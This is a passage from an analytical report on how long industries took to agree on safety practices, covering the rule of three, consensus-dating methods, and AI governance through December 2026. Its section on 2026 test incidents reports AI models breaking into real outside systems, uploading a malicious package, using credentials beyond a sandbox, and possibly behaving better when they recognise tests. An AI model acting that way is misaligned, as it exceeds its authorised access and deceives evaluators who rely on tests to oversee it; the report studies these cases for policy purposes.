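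A delay was avoidable if the remedy required no new knowledge. Most of the avoidable delay came from resistance and a lack of authority. It includes all 35 years between the Philadelphia panel and the 1852 act, and the 32 years without a safety test for medicines. It also includes at least 14 years of the delay over proof of effectiveness, counting from the streptomycin trial, and perhaps 20 years of the delay over severe nuclear accidents, counting from the Reactor Safety Study.

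Whether the delay in replacing leaded petrol was avoidable depends on the remedy. Proving harm at low doses had to wait for better measurements, but switching to a different additive did not. *Late lessons from early warnings* (European Environment Agency, 2013) reports that an alcohol additive was equally effective and that experts had assessed it as cleaner. By that account, switching additives could have avoided all 50 years of delay.

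### The rule of three

The worst accidents are rare, so industries can't avoid waiting some time for evidence. A simple calculation shows how much experience an industry needs before a clean record is good evidence of safety.

Suppose an event has a probability *p* of happening in each trial, where a trial could be an operation, a flight hour or a patient. The chance of getting through one trial without the event is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. To find the highest value of *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance at 5 per cent:

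(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a complication has not occurred in *n* operations, the 95 per cent upper bound on its true rate is 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher, a clean record would turn up less than one time in twenty. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the formula to surgeons for any series of more than 30 patients. A record of 100 operations without a death is compatible with a death rate of up to 3 per cent, although the surgeon may feel that the operation is safe.

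The same formula implies that an industry needs about three million trials without an event to show that the event's rate is below one in a million.

| Target | Clean experience needed | Experience available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion flight hours | 3 billion hours | 78.3 million hours in 2025; 1.97 billion since 1959 |
| 1 in 10,000 reactor-years | 30,000 reactor-years | 415 reactors in operation; 20,551 reactor-years in total |
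| 1 in 10,000 patients | 30,000 patients | Several hundred to several thousand in the largest trials before approval |

The flight hours come from Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), which covers larger jets worldwide but excludes those built in the Soviet Union, its successor states and China. At the 2025 rate, the whole fleet would need 38 years to log three billion hours. But the one-in-a-billion limit applies to each catastrophic failure condition on each type of aircraft. A fleet of 1,000 airliners of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would have to fly for 1,000 years without such a failure to reach the same total.

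Fatal accidents of all kinds are common enough to measure. Boeing counts 645 since 1959, or about one in every three million flight hours. Even that count depends on definitions. It leaves out the Air India crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people, because an international group had classed its cause as undetermined.

A new nuclear design with ten reactors in service would need to run for 3,000 years without core damage to demonstrate a rate below one in 10,000 reactor-years. The rule of three does not apply to the world's reactors as a whole, because they have had accidents. Counting only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, and treating Fukushima as one accident, the rate based on IAEA figures to January 2026 is about one in 6,900 reactor-years. That is worse than the American target of one in 10,000, but if the true rate were exactly on target, three or more accidents would still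 happen by chance about one time in three. Almost seventy years of nuclear power are therefore not enough to show whether the world's reactors have met the target.

Drug companies can measure how often a rare reaction occurs, but only by selling the drug. If 3,000 people take a medicine in trials and none has a particular reaction, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. If the rate is one in 10,000, the trials had only a 26 per cent chance of producing a case. If a million people then take the drug, about 100 will have the reaction.

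The same arithmetic shows when a lack of evidence is a poor reason for delaying agreement. About one American boiler in 500 exploded each year in the 1880s. Inspectors needed 1,500 boiler-years without an explosion to show that a precaution had brought the rate below that. The 100,000 boilers in service provided that much experience in less than a week.

Safer industries learn more slowly from accidents. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* reports that jets had more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959 and fewer than five in 1969. Today's investigators have far fewer accidents to study than those in 1959 did, and must look for rarer causes.

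### Models and precursors

An industry that can't count its worst accidents has to estimate their likelihood from events it can count. One way is to build a model. Aircraft engineers, for example, multiply the failure rates of separate hydraulic systems to estimate how often all of them will fail together, but the estimate is reliable only if the systems fail independently.

The other way to learn about rare accidents is to study precursors, such as near misses. If a relief valve sticks open 100 times for every core melt that follows, operators collect evidence about stuck valves 100 times as fast as evidence about melts. They still have to estimate how often a stuck valve leads to a melt, which depends on what crews know and do.

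Both approaches require people to agree on a model before accidents can show whether it is right. This helps explain why the Reactor Safety Study was broadly useful but did not persuade its critics, since waiting a few years would not have settled the argument.

Statisticians also warn against applying the rule of three too mechanically. Suppose an aircraft has 100 possible failure conditions and none has occurred in *n* hours. The upper bound for each is 3/*n*, and adding up 100 such bounds gives 300/*n*. But no failure of any kind has occurred in those *n* hours, so the bound for all of them together is also 3/*n*. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes the general point that combining such bounds compounds the pessimism. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends including whatever else people know about the hazard, because it is "better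 to be candid than conservative".

That is good advice when the other knowledge is sound. Comet's designers had other knowledge from a fatigue test, but it misled them. The rule of three is useful partly because it shows how much of a safety claim rests on experience and how much on beliefs about the design.

### Histories of early warnings

Two research projects have studied delay across many subjects. The larger is by the European Environment Agency, an EU body, which published volumes of case histories in 2001 and 2013. The first drew twelve lessons from 14 cases, including asbestos, benzene, mad cow disease and the ozone layer. One lesson was to avoid "paralysis by analysis" by acting when there are reasonable grounds for concern. The agency chose the cases for the second volume on the advice of its editors, advisers and an academy of specialists in environmental health. Each author answered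 the same seven questions, and outside experts reviewed the chapters.

The chapters on health hazards in the 2013 volume share three themes: there was more than enough evidence to act much earlier, companies were slow and sometimes obstructive, and independent research was valuable. The European Environment Agency also lists as reasons for delay the novelty of the problems, inconsistent evaluation of the evidence, opposition from companies and established scientists, and institutions that favoured the status quo.

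Established scientists belong on that list because of cases such as Minamata in Japan, where the chemical company Chisso released methylmercury into a bay and poisoned people who ate the fish. Officials identified the disease in 1956 and traced it to factory waste, but they did not concede that methylmercury was the cause until 1968, the year the company stopped using the process that produced it. Part of the delay came from a mistaken medical consensus that the poison could not cross the placenta, which made doctors slow to see the damage to unborn children.

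Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner, who wrote the second volume's chapter on false alarms, examined 88 cases that somebody had described as unnecessary regulation. They accepted only four as false alarms: the American response to swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize. In most of the rest, the risk was real, the question was still open, or the authorities had never regulated. They conclude that fear of false alarms "is misplaced", whereas critics of precaution object that early warnings are often false and that acting on all of them would be costly.

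The chapter's 88 cases are ones people had complained about, so they can show that many complaints were wrong but not what share of all warnings prove false. Finding that share would require a list of every serious warning made at the time, including the forgotten ones. The swine flu response caused some deaths, so the harm from false alarms isn't only financial. The NIH's first rules on recombinant DNA are another example of the downsides of precaution.

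The agency also wanted authors who had been substantially involved in their subjects. Needleman, for example, co-wrote the chapter on leaded petrol. These authors knew the evidence well, but few were likely to conclude that the authorities had been right to wait.

### Measuring when scientists stop arguing

In *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010), the sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman introduced a way to estimate when scientists came to agree by looking at who cites whom, without asking experts. When researchers are divided, each camp tends to cite its own papers, and the camps merge as researchers come to agree.

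The procedure has four steps:

1. Search a database for papers on a question, such as whether sunlight causes cancer.
2. Divide the papers into overlapping periods and map the citations within each.
3. Have a computer find the groups of papers that cite one another most.
4. Calculate how separate the groups are, adjust for the number of papers, and follow the result over time.

Modularity measures separation as the share of citations that stay within a group, minus the share that would do so by chance. If two camps of equal size never cite each other, all citations stay within a camp, compared with half by chance, so modularity is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If 55 per cent of citations stay within the same camps, modularity is 0.05. *Clusters*, a set of lecture slides on the method, uses 0.5 to illustrate rivalry and 0.05 to illustrate consensus.

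Shwed and Bearman applied this to six questions that scientists now regard as settled and two that were in dispute, according to the project report on Grantome, a website about research grants. They found three patterns, which they call spiral, cyclical and flat in *Symmetry Is Beautiful* (2012). Research on climate change followed a spiral, in which scientists answered the main question and moved on to new ones. Research on smoking and cancer was cyclical, returning to old questions. Research on vaccines and autism was flat, because the controversy came from outside science.

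Skeptical Science's *Exxon climate revelations are just part of a long history* puts agreement on the human causes of climate change in the early 1990s, whereas the smoking literature took decades to settle. It attributes the difference partly to tobacco companies, which could easily pay for studies that found no effect and get them published. Another reason, based on Shwed and Bearman's interviews, is that some of the dispute in the 1970s came from scientists who were trying to develop a safer cigarette.

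Official bodies sometimes acted before scientists agreed. adams and Light (2015), in *Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes*, note that the US Surgeon General's first report on smoking came before citation networks showed a consensus. The international climate panel's 1995 report came soon after the sharpest fall in disagreement, and its 2007 report came long afterwards. Legislators regulating boilers and medicines also acted at times that had little to do with the state of the science.

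adams and Light also tested the method on a question then before the US Supreme Court, whether children of same-sex parents fare differently from other children. In about 19,400 papers, disagreement fell from the mid-1980s and stayed low after the mid-1990s. The authors then read the most cited papers to learn what researchers had agreed on, because modularity cannot show that, and found a consensus of "no differences". When they repeated the analysis on smaller sets of papers closer to the court documents, agreement appeared to come later. Even a mechanical method therefore gives a date that depends on where the researcher draws the boundary.

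*Detecting Communities through Network Data* (2012), a critique by Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark, objects that a paper may cite another only to attack it, so heavy citation between two camps could mean a fierce argument. Shwed and Bearman reply that the critics misunderstood the role of the groups, and that sorting friendly citations from hostile ones would bring back the expert judgement they wanted to avoid. This explains why they left hostile citations in, but doesn't show that those citations are harmless.

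Some evidence supports the basic assumption. In *How Do We Know When We Know Something* (Boston University School of Public Health, 2017), the epidemiologist Sandro Galea reports that authors in the dispute over salt and health were 50 per cent more likely to cite papers that shared their position. The method is probably good at detecting entrenched camps but less good at dating when they dissolve. It also dates agreement on a single scientific question, which is only part of milestone 2.

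### Limits of the comparison

The table's eleven rows are too few to separate the effects of five causes. If each cause is either present or absent, there are 32 combinations, most of which don't appear in the table. Aviation had willing companies, a powerful regulator and frequent accidents at the same time, so nobody can tell from its history which mattered most.

The cases are also famous and mostly completed, which could bias the results in opposite directions. Historians often write about disasters and long struggles, but seldom about an industry that adopted a precaution early and without dispute, which would make agreement look slower than it usually is. Leaving out industries that have never agreed makes it look faster. If five of ten industries agree after 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 years and the other five are still arguing after 60, the average for the completed cases is 30 years, but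 that average leaves out the five slowest industries.

The same problem makes recent industries look quick. By 2026, an industry that began in 1957 could have a completed delay of at most 69 years, whereas anaesthesia had time for one of 140. The later cases in the table tend to have shorter delays, but this alone is weak evidence that societies have learned to agree faster.

The cases are not independent either. Most are American and went through the same Congress and courts. Midgley helped to create both leaded petrol and CFCs. Nuclear analysts took fault trees from missile engineers, and the Three Mile Island accident led to both INPO and new interest in risk assessment. The European Environment Agency's volumes also cover lead, ozone, Chernobyl and Fukushima, so their agreement with the table is partly the same evidence counted twice.

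Hindsight distorts the dates when hazards were named more than it distorts the other dates. The Philadelphia panel of 1817 looks prescient because its advice proved right. Legislators at the time also heard that boilers exploded because water turned into hydrogen, and they had no easy way to know whom to believe. Picking out the correct warning afterwards makes the delay look more foolish than it was.

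Röhrlich argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that it is too simple to say the shock of Hiroshima and Nagasaki convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several people involved at the time believed the spread was unstoppable, and governments did not establish the IAEA until 1957. They then adopted the controls that states would accept rather than the most foolproof ones.

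A fairer test would start with every serious warning experts had issued by a fixed date, such as 1970, and track what happened to each, including those that proved wrong. This would show how often early warnings are right, which a collection of famous cases cannot.

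## AI's record so far, to December 2026

The AI industry has not yet agreed on how to manage risk, so a collection of completed agreements leaves it out. By December 2026, experts had named AI's main hazards, and most leading companies had published policies on some of them. The European Union and California had turned parts of those policies into legal duties. But no authority had published a limit on how likely a catastrophe could be before a company must stop.

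| Date | Step | Force |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | US AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary |
| February and December 2023 | ISO/IEC standards on AI risk management and AI management systems | Voluntary |
| September 2023 | Anthropic's safety framework, the first from a leading AI company | Company policy |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit | Voluntary |
| January 2025 | First full International AI Safety Report | Review of evidence |
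| July 2025 | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary way to meet a legal duty |
| September 2025 | California's frontier AI law | Binding from January 2026 |
| February 2026 | Second International AI Safety Report | Review of evidence |
| June 2026 | US executive order on reviewing frontier models | Voluntary on paper |
| September 2026 | White House accord with six companies | Voluntary |

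### Warnings and general standards

Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control eventually. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that a machine might pursue a purpose its makers had specified badly. Neither had a dangerous system to study, and for decades few researchers worked on the problem. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. At the time, some people worried about highly capable AI, while others ignored the subject or considered it science fiction.

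More specific warnings came shortly before companies began selling large language models. In 2018 researchers described how criminals and governments could use AI for hacking and disinformation, and in 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of GPT-2 because it feared misuse. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

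General standards appeared the same year. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary framework. Organisations that follow it set out what an AI system is for and whom it could affect, then measure and manage the risks. Two international bodies, ISO and IEC, jointly issued a guide to AI risk management, ISO/IEC 23894, and a standard for running an organisation that uses AI, ISO/IEC 42001.

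These documents arrived just as the technology changed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that the ISO/IEC standards mainly address narrow AI systems, which do one kind of job. An inspector can ask what a tool for reading X-rays is meant to do and who will use it, but a general-purpose model has no single intended use, and other companies adapt it and build it into products its maker never sees. NIST added guidance on generative AI in 2024, but there is no standard way to list all the parts and suppliers behind such a product or to divide responsibility among the companies involved.

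### Company frameworks and the Seoul commitments

Meanwhile, AI companies wrote their own rules. Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Each company named some dangerous abilities, promised to test for them and set capability thresholds (levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards).

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind by the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds. Each company would choose its own thresholds, so the companies agreed on the form of a policy but not on how much risk it should allow.

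*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared five of the resulting frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta, with established standards, including the one for medical devices. The frameworks had a similar structure but differed in their terms and procedures. They also set their scope differently from the standards. A risk management standard describes how to look for hazards and leaves the user to list them. Most of the company frameworks start from a fixed list, typically including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and explain much less about how the company would discover a danger that isn't on it.

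OpenAI's framework covers a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. A harm that builds up slowly, or that nobody yet knows how to measure, could fall outside it however serious the harm became. Meta's criteria are similar but do not require the risk to be measurable.

The frameworks also rarely explain why a threshold is set where it is. Most describe a scenario to avoid, such as a model that helps a novice make a weapon, without estimating how likely it is. When a company uses several levels, such as "high" and "critical", it is unclear whether "high" means the same amount of risk for cyberattacks as for biological weapons. Anthropic explains its choice more fully than most. It modelled its levels loosely on the American biosafety levels, which set the precautions for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The biologists at Asilomar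 also matched levels of containment to risks they could not calculate.

In some respects the companies were ahead of the standards. Anthropic and Microsoft use quick early tests to decide which models need a deeper assessment, some companies' frameworks include procedures for reporting serious incidents, and OpenAI's framework provides for outside testers. General risk management standards rarely cover these practices. ISO also reviews its standards only every five years, so a standard published in 2023 would not be due for review until 2028.

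Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the discipline of the standards with the specific tests of the frameworks. That seems sensible, but they compared written policies, which don't show how well companies follow them. They also chose five of the longest-established frameworks, so the comparison doesn't cover developers that have weaker ones or none.

### Law in Europe and California

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A code of practice explains how they can comply. Independent experts drafted it in about nine months, with comments from around a thousand participants. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the legal deadline. The code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks;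 loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation.

Companies can comply with the Act in other ways, but most leading Western developers signed, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign at all.

The code goes further than most company frameworks. Ziosi and colleagues report that it requires developers to decide what risk is acceptable and leave a safety margin, in case their tests miss a capability, the model improves after testing or someone gets round a safeguard. Company frameworks often lack this margin. Signatories must also involve independent assessors in some cases, monitor models after release and give their reasons for releasing them.

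The code goes a long way towards a shared procedure, but it doesn't give developers a shared measure of risk. One company may call a risk "moderate", while another gives a range of probabilities and a range of costs in euros. Both can comply, and nobody could tell from their reports which model was more dangerous.

Another part of the AI Act, which mostly covers particular uses of AI rather than frontier models, set legal duties before the technical standards were ready. Its rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026, but the European standards bodies fell behind with the documents that would tell companies how to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules until those documents were ready, or until December 2027 at the latest for most such uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Similarly, the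 FDA did not define an adequate study until seven years after Congress required proof that drugs work.

California's governor signed the state's frontier AI law in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report certain serious incidents to the state, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It sets no limit on how likely such an incident may be, and developers choose their own thresholds here too.

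### Break-ins during tests, July to September 2026

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

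In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. Anthropic was judging its own products, but it criticized them when it could have blamed everything on the configuration error. British government testers separately reported another incident.

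Meta confirmed that one of its models had also entered another company's systems during a test, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

These four incidents are the kind of evidence that Karnofsky said was missing in 2024. They show that a capable model can cross a boundary its testers thought was secure, and that more than one developer had the problem. They don't show how often this happens, because nobody has published the number of comparable tests that ended without a break-in.

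No general system required the companies to share what they had learned. Airlines were in a similar position before the TWA crash near Dulles. Ziosi and colleagues found in April that legal duties to report AI incidents were concentrated in the EU and that databases elsewhere relied on voluntary reports. They also found no shared definition of a reportable incident, and cited research in which only a small fraction of reported incidents led to any visible response. California now requires some reports, but a loss of control must be reported only if someone dies or is injured, so a break-in that hurt nobody would probably not qualify.

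On 28 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's safety chief said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's next model in the same series, did much better on one relevant test. It used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened test environment in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). The new model also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. Some of the improvement could therefore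 come from the model behaving well because it recognised a test, which would make the figures less reassuring.

### Federal review and the White House accord

The US government had begun to intervene before the break-ins became public. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary framework under which officials could examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google called the order an important step, according to Fortune (2026).

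Within weeks the government went beyond voluntary review. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. Officials had shown that they could keep a model off the market, but they had not published a limit that developers could design for.

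On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly wrote the draft after proposing the idea at a state dinner for China's president (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Meta had refused to sign the European code a year earlier.

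The accord contained four commitments and no dates. The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports:

| Commitment by each company | Due |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Take on an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
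| Publish a plan, with dates, for introducing technical controls | End of December 2026 |
| Bring minimum internal standards for the controls into effect | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord | End of January 2027 |

None of these deadlines had passed by 6 December. The companies have to hire auditors by the end of the year, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

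The controls are meant partly to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Models had accessed systems this way in the tests, and the companies signed the accord 20 days after the last of Anthropic's disclosures. The timing makes a connection plausible but doesn't establish one, and the reported account of how the accord began centres on Zuckerberg and the state dinner.

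Much depends on the auditors. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance services and would gain from stricter rules on who may do the work. In Desai (2026), published in *Schellman CEO* under a headline about a "giant loophole" in the deal, she asked who would audit the auditors. Although her firm has a stake in the answer, independent research supports the concern. Ziosi and colleagues cite studies of early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, decided what the assessor could examine and sometimes could block publication of bad results. Assessors who see only a model's outputs also tend to miss dangers they could find with deeper access.

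The 1838 steamboat act, which had no detectable effect on explosions, also let owners pay their inspectors and did not specify a test. The accord's "minimum internal standards" could provide a test, but because they are internal, each of the six companies could write a different one.

### What remains unagreed

Ziosi and colleagues went through risk management stage by stage and listed questions that nobody has settled. They sorted the questions into three types. Some reflect a lack of scientific or technical consensus. Others arise because AI practice conflicts with established risk management, or because established methods do not fit AI. The remainder are failures of implementation, where people broadly agree on what to do but don't do it properly. Counting the questions in the paper gives 39:

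| Stage | Lack of consensus | Conflict with established methods | Poor implementation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Identifying risks | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5, including one unlabelled |
| Analysing risks | 5 | 4 | 2 | 11 |
| Deciding what is acceptable | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Reducing risks | 2 | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| Total | 8 | 18 | 12 | 39 |

Only eight of the 39 have the label that best matches Karnofsky's explanation that the science is too hard and too new. Twelve concern things companies and regulators could do better with what they already know, such as making audits independent or deciding which incidents to report.

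These counts don't measure what share of the delay comes from ignorance. The list is meant to be illustrative, and the paper warns that an area may have few listed problems because people understand it too poorly to describe them. Many of the conflicts with established methods also involve missing knowledge, including the one over how to identify possible accidents that have never happened before. Still, the counts suggest that better science alone would leave many problems unsolved.

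One way AI risk management conflicts with established methods is its use of capability thresholds. Aviation and nuclear power use criteria based on harm and its likelihood. British nuclear regulators, for instance, treat a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, which is only one part of the risk.

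A made-up example shows how much this can leave out. Suppose a model raises an attacker's chance of success from 1 to 3 per cent, and one user in ten million would attempt an attack. If the developer offers the model to 100 million people, ten of them will try, and the model will add an average of 0.2 successful attacks. If the developer offers it to only 1,000 similar users, it will add an average of 0.000002. The model has the same abilities and crosses the same threshold in both cases, but the risk differs by a factor of 100,000.

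Companies have a reasonable defence for relying on lists of dangerous abilities. They can test what a model does before releasing it, but they have no accident record from which to estimate how many people would misuse it. The AEC relied on lists of credible accidents for a similar reason, but those lists emphasised the wrong accidents. The companies' lists could likewise emphasise the wrong abilities.

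Test results are also uncertain. Testers may use weaker tools than later users will have, and small changes in the wording of a prompt can alter the results. Advanced models may undermine the tests. Even an accurate test of a model's abilities doesn't show how well its safeguards will work. In one public competition, participants made more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies.

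Many developers also judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds compared with some baseline. This is sensible because withholding instructions from a chatbot prevents little harm if an attacker could find them in a library. But developers use different baselines, including what people can do without AI, the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. The same model could add a lot of risk compared with a world without AI and none compared with a competitor's model.

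A baseline that moves with each release can also hide a steady increase. If a company lets every model carry up to 10 per cent more risk than the one before, then after ten releases the risk could be:

1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 times the original level

No single release would have broken the company's rule. If companies compare themselves with one another, one company's increase in risk can also justify the next company's. European transport regulators use a comparison too, but they require a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones, so the permitted risk can't gradually rise.

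Few companies explain how they would add up different risks. If a model carried ten independent risks, each with a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be nearly 10 per cent. A company that checked each risk separately against a 2 per cent limit would still approve the model. British aviation officials avoided this problem by setting one limit for all system failures combined, then dividing it up. AI companies would also have to decide how to compare deaths with lost privacy or damaged elections, though these harms may have no common unit.

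Outsiders know least about how companies use models internally. Developers often use their most advanced systems inside the company before releasing them, and Ziosi and colleagues cite research suggesting that formal rules for deciding when to do so may be largely absent. Ziosi also led the comparison of company frameworks, with several of the same colleagues, so the two papers' similar conclusions do not independently confirm each other.

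### Whether experts are converging

The two International AI Safety Reports come closest to an official summary of what experts agree on. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, chaired both. About 100 experts contributed to each, and some 30 governments nominated advisers. The reports review the evidence and describe disagreements, but do not recommend policies. A jointly written report shows what its contributors were willing to publish together, but not how many held each view or how strongly.

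For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 risks in late 2025. They used a Delphi study, in which people answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their minds. After three rounds, the experts were still divided about what mattered most.

Each expert chose three top concerns. The most popular, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8 per cent of the lists, followed by the concentration of power at 23.5 per cent. If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have appeared on 12.5 per cent, about half the leading figure. When they rated severity on a scale from 1 to 5, the top five risks all scored between 3.44 and 3.49.

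The experts agreed more about who should act. For nearly all the risks, the typical expert considered both the developers of general-purpose AI and public authorities highly responsible. The experts also mostly agreed on which groups and industries were extremely vulnerable, but they agreed much less often on which were moderately vulnerable.

On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if nobody took further precautions. With practical, cost-effective precautions, they still put five above 10 per cent. These figures are less alarming than they sound, because a catastrophe could mean either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a cyberattack that cost that much would count even if it killed nobody. The figures are also averages of personal judgements, and experts rating the same risk could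 have imagined quite different disasters.

The Delphi study records views at one moment, and researchers would need to ask the same question repeatedly to find out whether views are converging. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median answer as 5 per cent and the mean as 16.2 per cent. The mean was higher because some respondents gave very high figures. People attending a public event on the subject at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5 per cent beforehand, but they had chosen to attend and answered a slightly different question.

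Repeated surveys offer a better record of opinions about timing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date by which researchers expected AI to outperform people at every task moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The typical researcher came to expect such AI sooner, but the change in the median doesn't show whether researchers' answers moved closer together, or what harm they expect from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys the same panel of experts repeatedly, which is a better way to detect whether their views are converging.

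The reasons for disagreement affect how quickly it could end. *Why They Disagree* (2025) traced about 40 per cent of the root disagreements over existential risk to different beliefs about what causes what, about 26 per cent to different forecasts, and only 19 per cent to disputes about present facts. More data may therefore persuade fewer people than hoped, unless it also shows how a harm would come about. The break-ins of 2026 could help because investigators can study how each one happened. The surveys described here either came before the break-ins or did not measure their effect, so they can't show whether the incidents brought experts closer to agreement.

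### Where AI stands on the four milestones

| Milestone | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Naming the hazard | Reached by 2019, before the first sales in 2020 |
| 2. Sharing scope and method | Partly reached |
| 3. Setting an acceptance criterion | Not reached |
| 4. Making the practice common or required | Reached for publishing policies, not for proven safeguards |

AI passed the first milestone early, as nuclear power did. Experts had described both misuse and loss of control before OpenAI sold access to GPT-3. People may still identify new hazards, but a lack of warnings cannot explain the delay since then.

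On the second milestone, companies and European officials share a short list of dangers headed by weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. There is little agreement on other dangers. Experts in the Delphi study ranked concentration of power among their main worries, but it is not one of the four risks that every signatory of the European code must assess. Most leading developers test for dangerous abilities, but they have no common way to turn the results into an estimate of risk. AI in 2026 therefore resembles nuclear power in the 1960s, which had a list of accidents and some engineering tests but no accepted way to calculate the overall risk.

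The third milestone is the furthest away. European signatories must set their own limits, California defines how much harm counts as a catastrophe, and the US government can block a model without publishing its reasons. None of these sets a maximum level of risk for every developer. The internal standards due on 31 January could include limits, but the definition requires a body with authority to set them, so limits that a company writes for itself would not count.

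The date for the fourth milestone depends on which practice counts. The EU began requiring developers to assess the most serious risks in August 2025, five years after the first sales, and California began requiring published frameworks in January 2026. If the practice is having a policy and testing against it, AI has reached the milestone faster than most of the industries in the earlier table. If the practice is using safeguards that an independent inspector has judged adequate by a common test, AI has not reached it, because no country yet requires this and no such test exists.

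## Whether AI can reach agreement faster

By December 2026, companies had been selling access to general-purpose language models for six years. Among earlier industries that already had a product on sale, nuclear power was the quickest to agree on a shared method and make it common practice. This took 14 years for its lists of credible accidents. AI developers can use methods and institutions that the first reactor builders lacked, but they also have to deal with attackers, products that change every few months, and models that may recognise when they are being tested.

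### Borrowed methods and existing institutions

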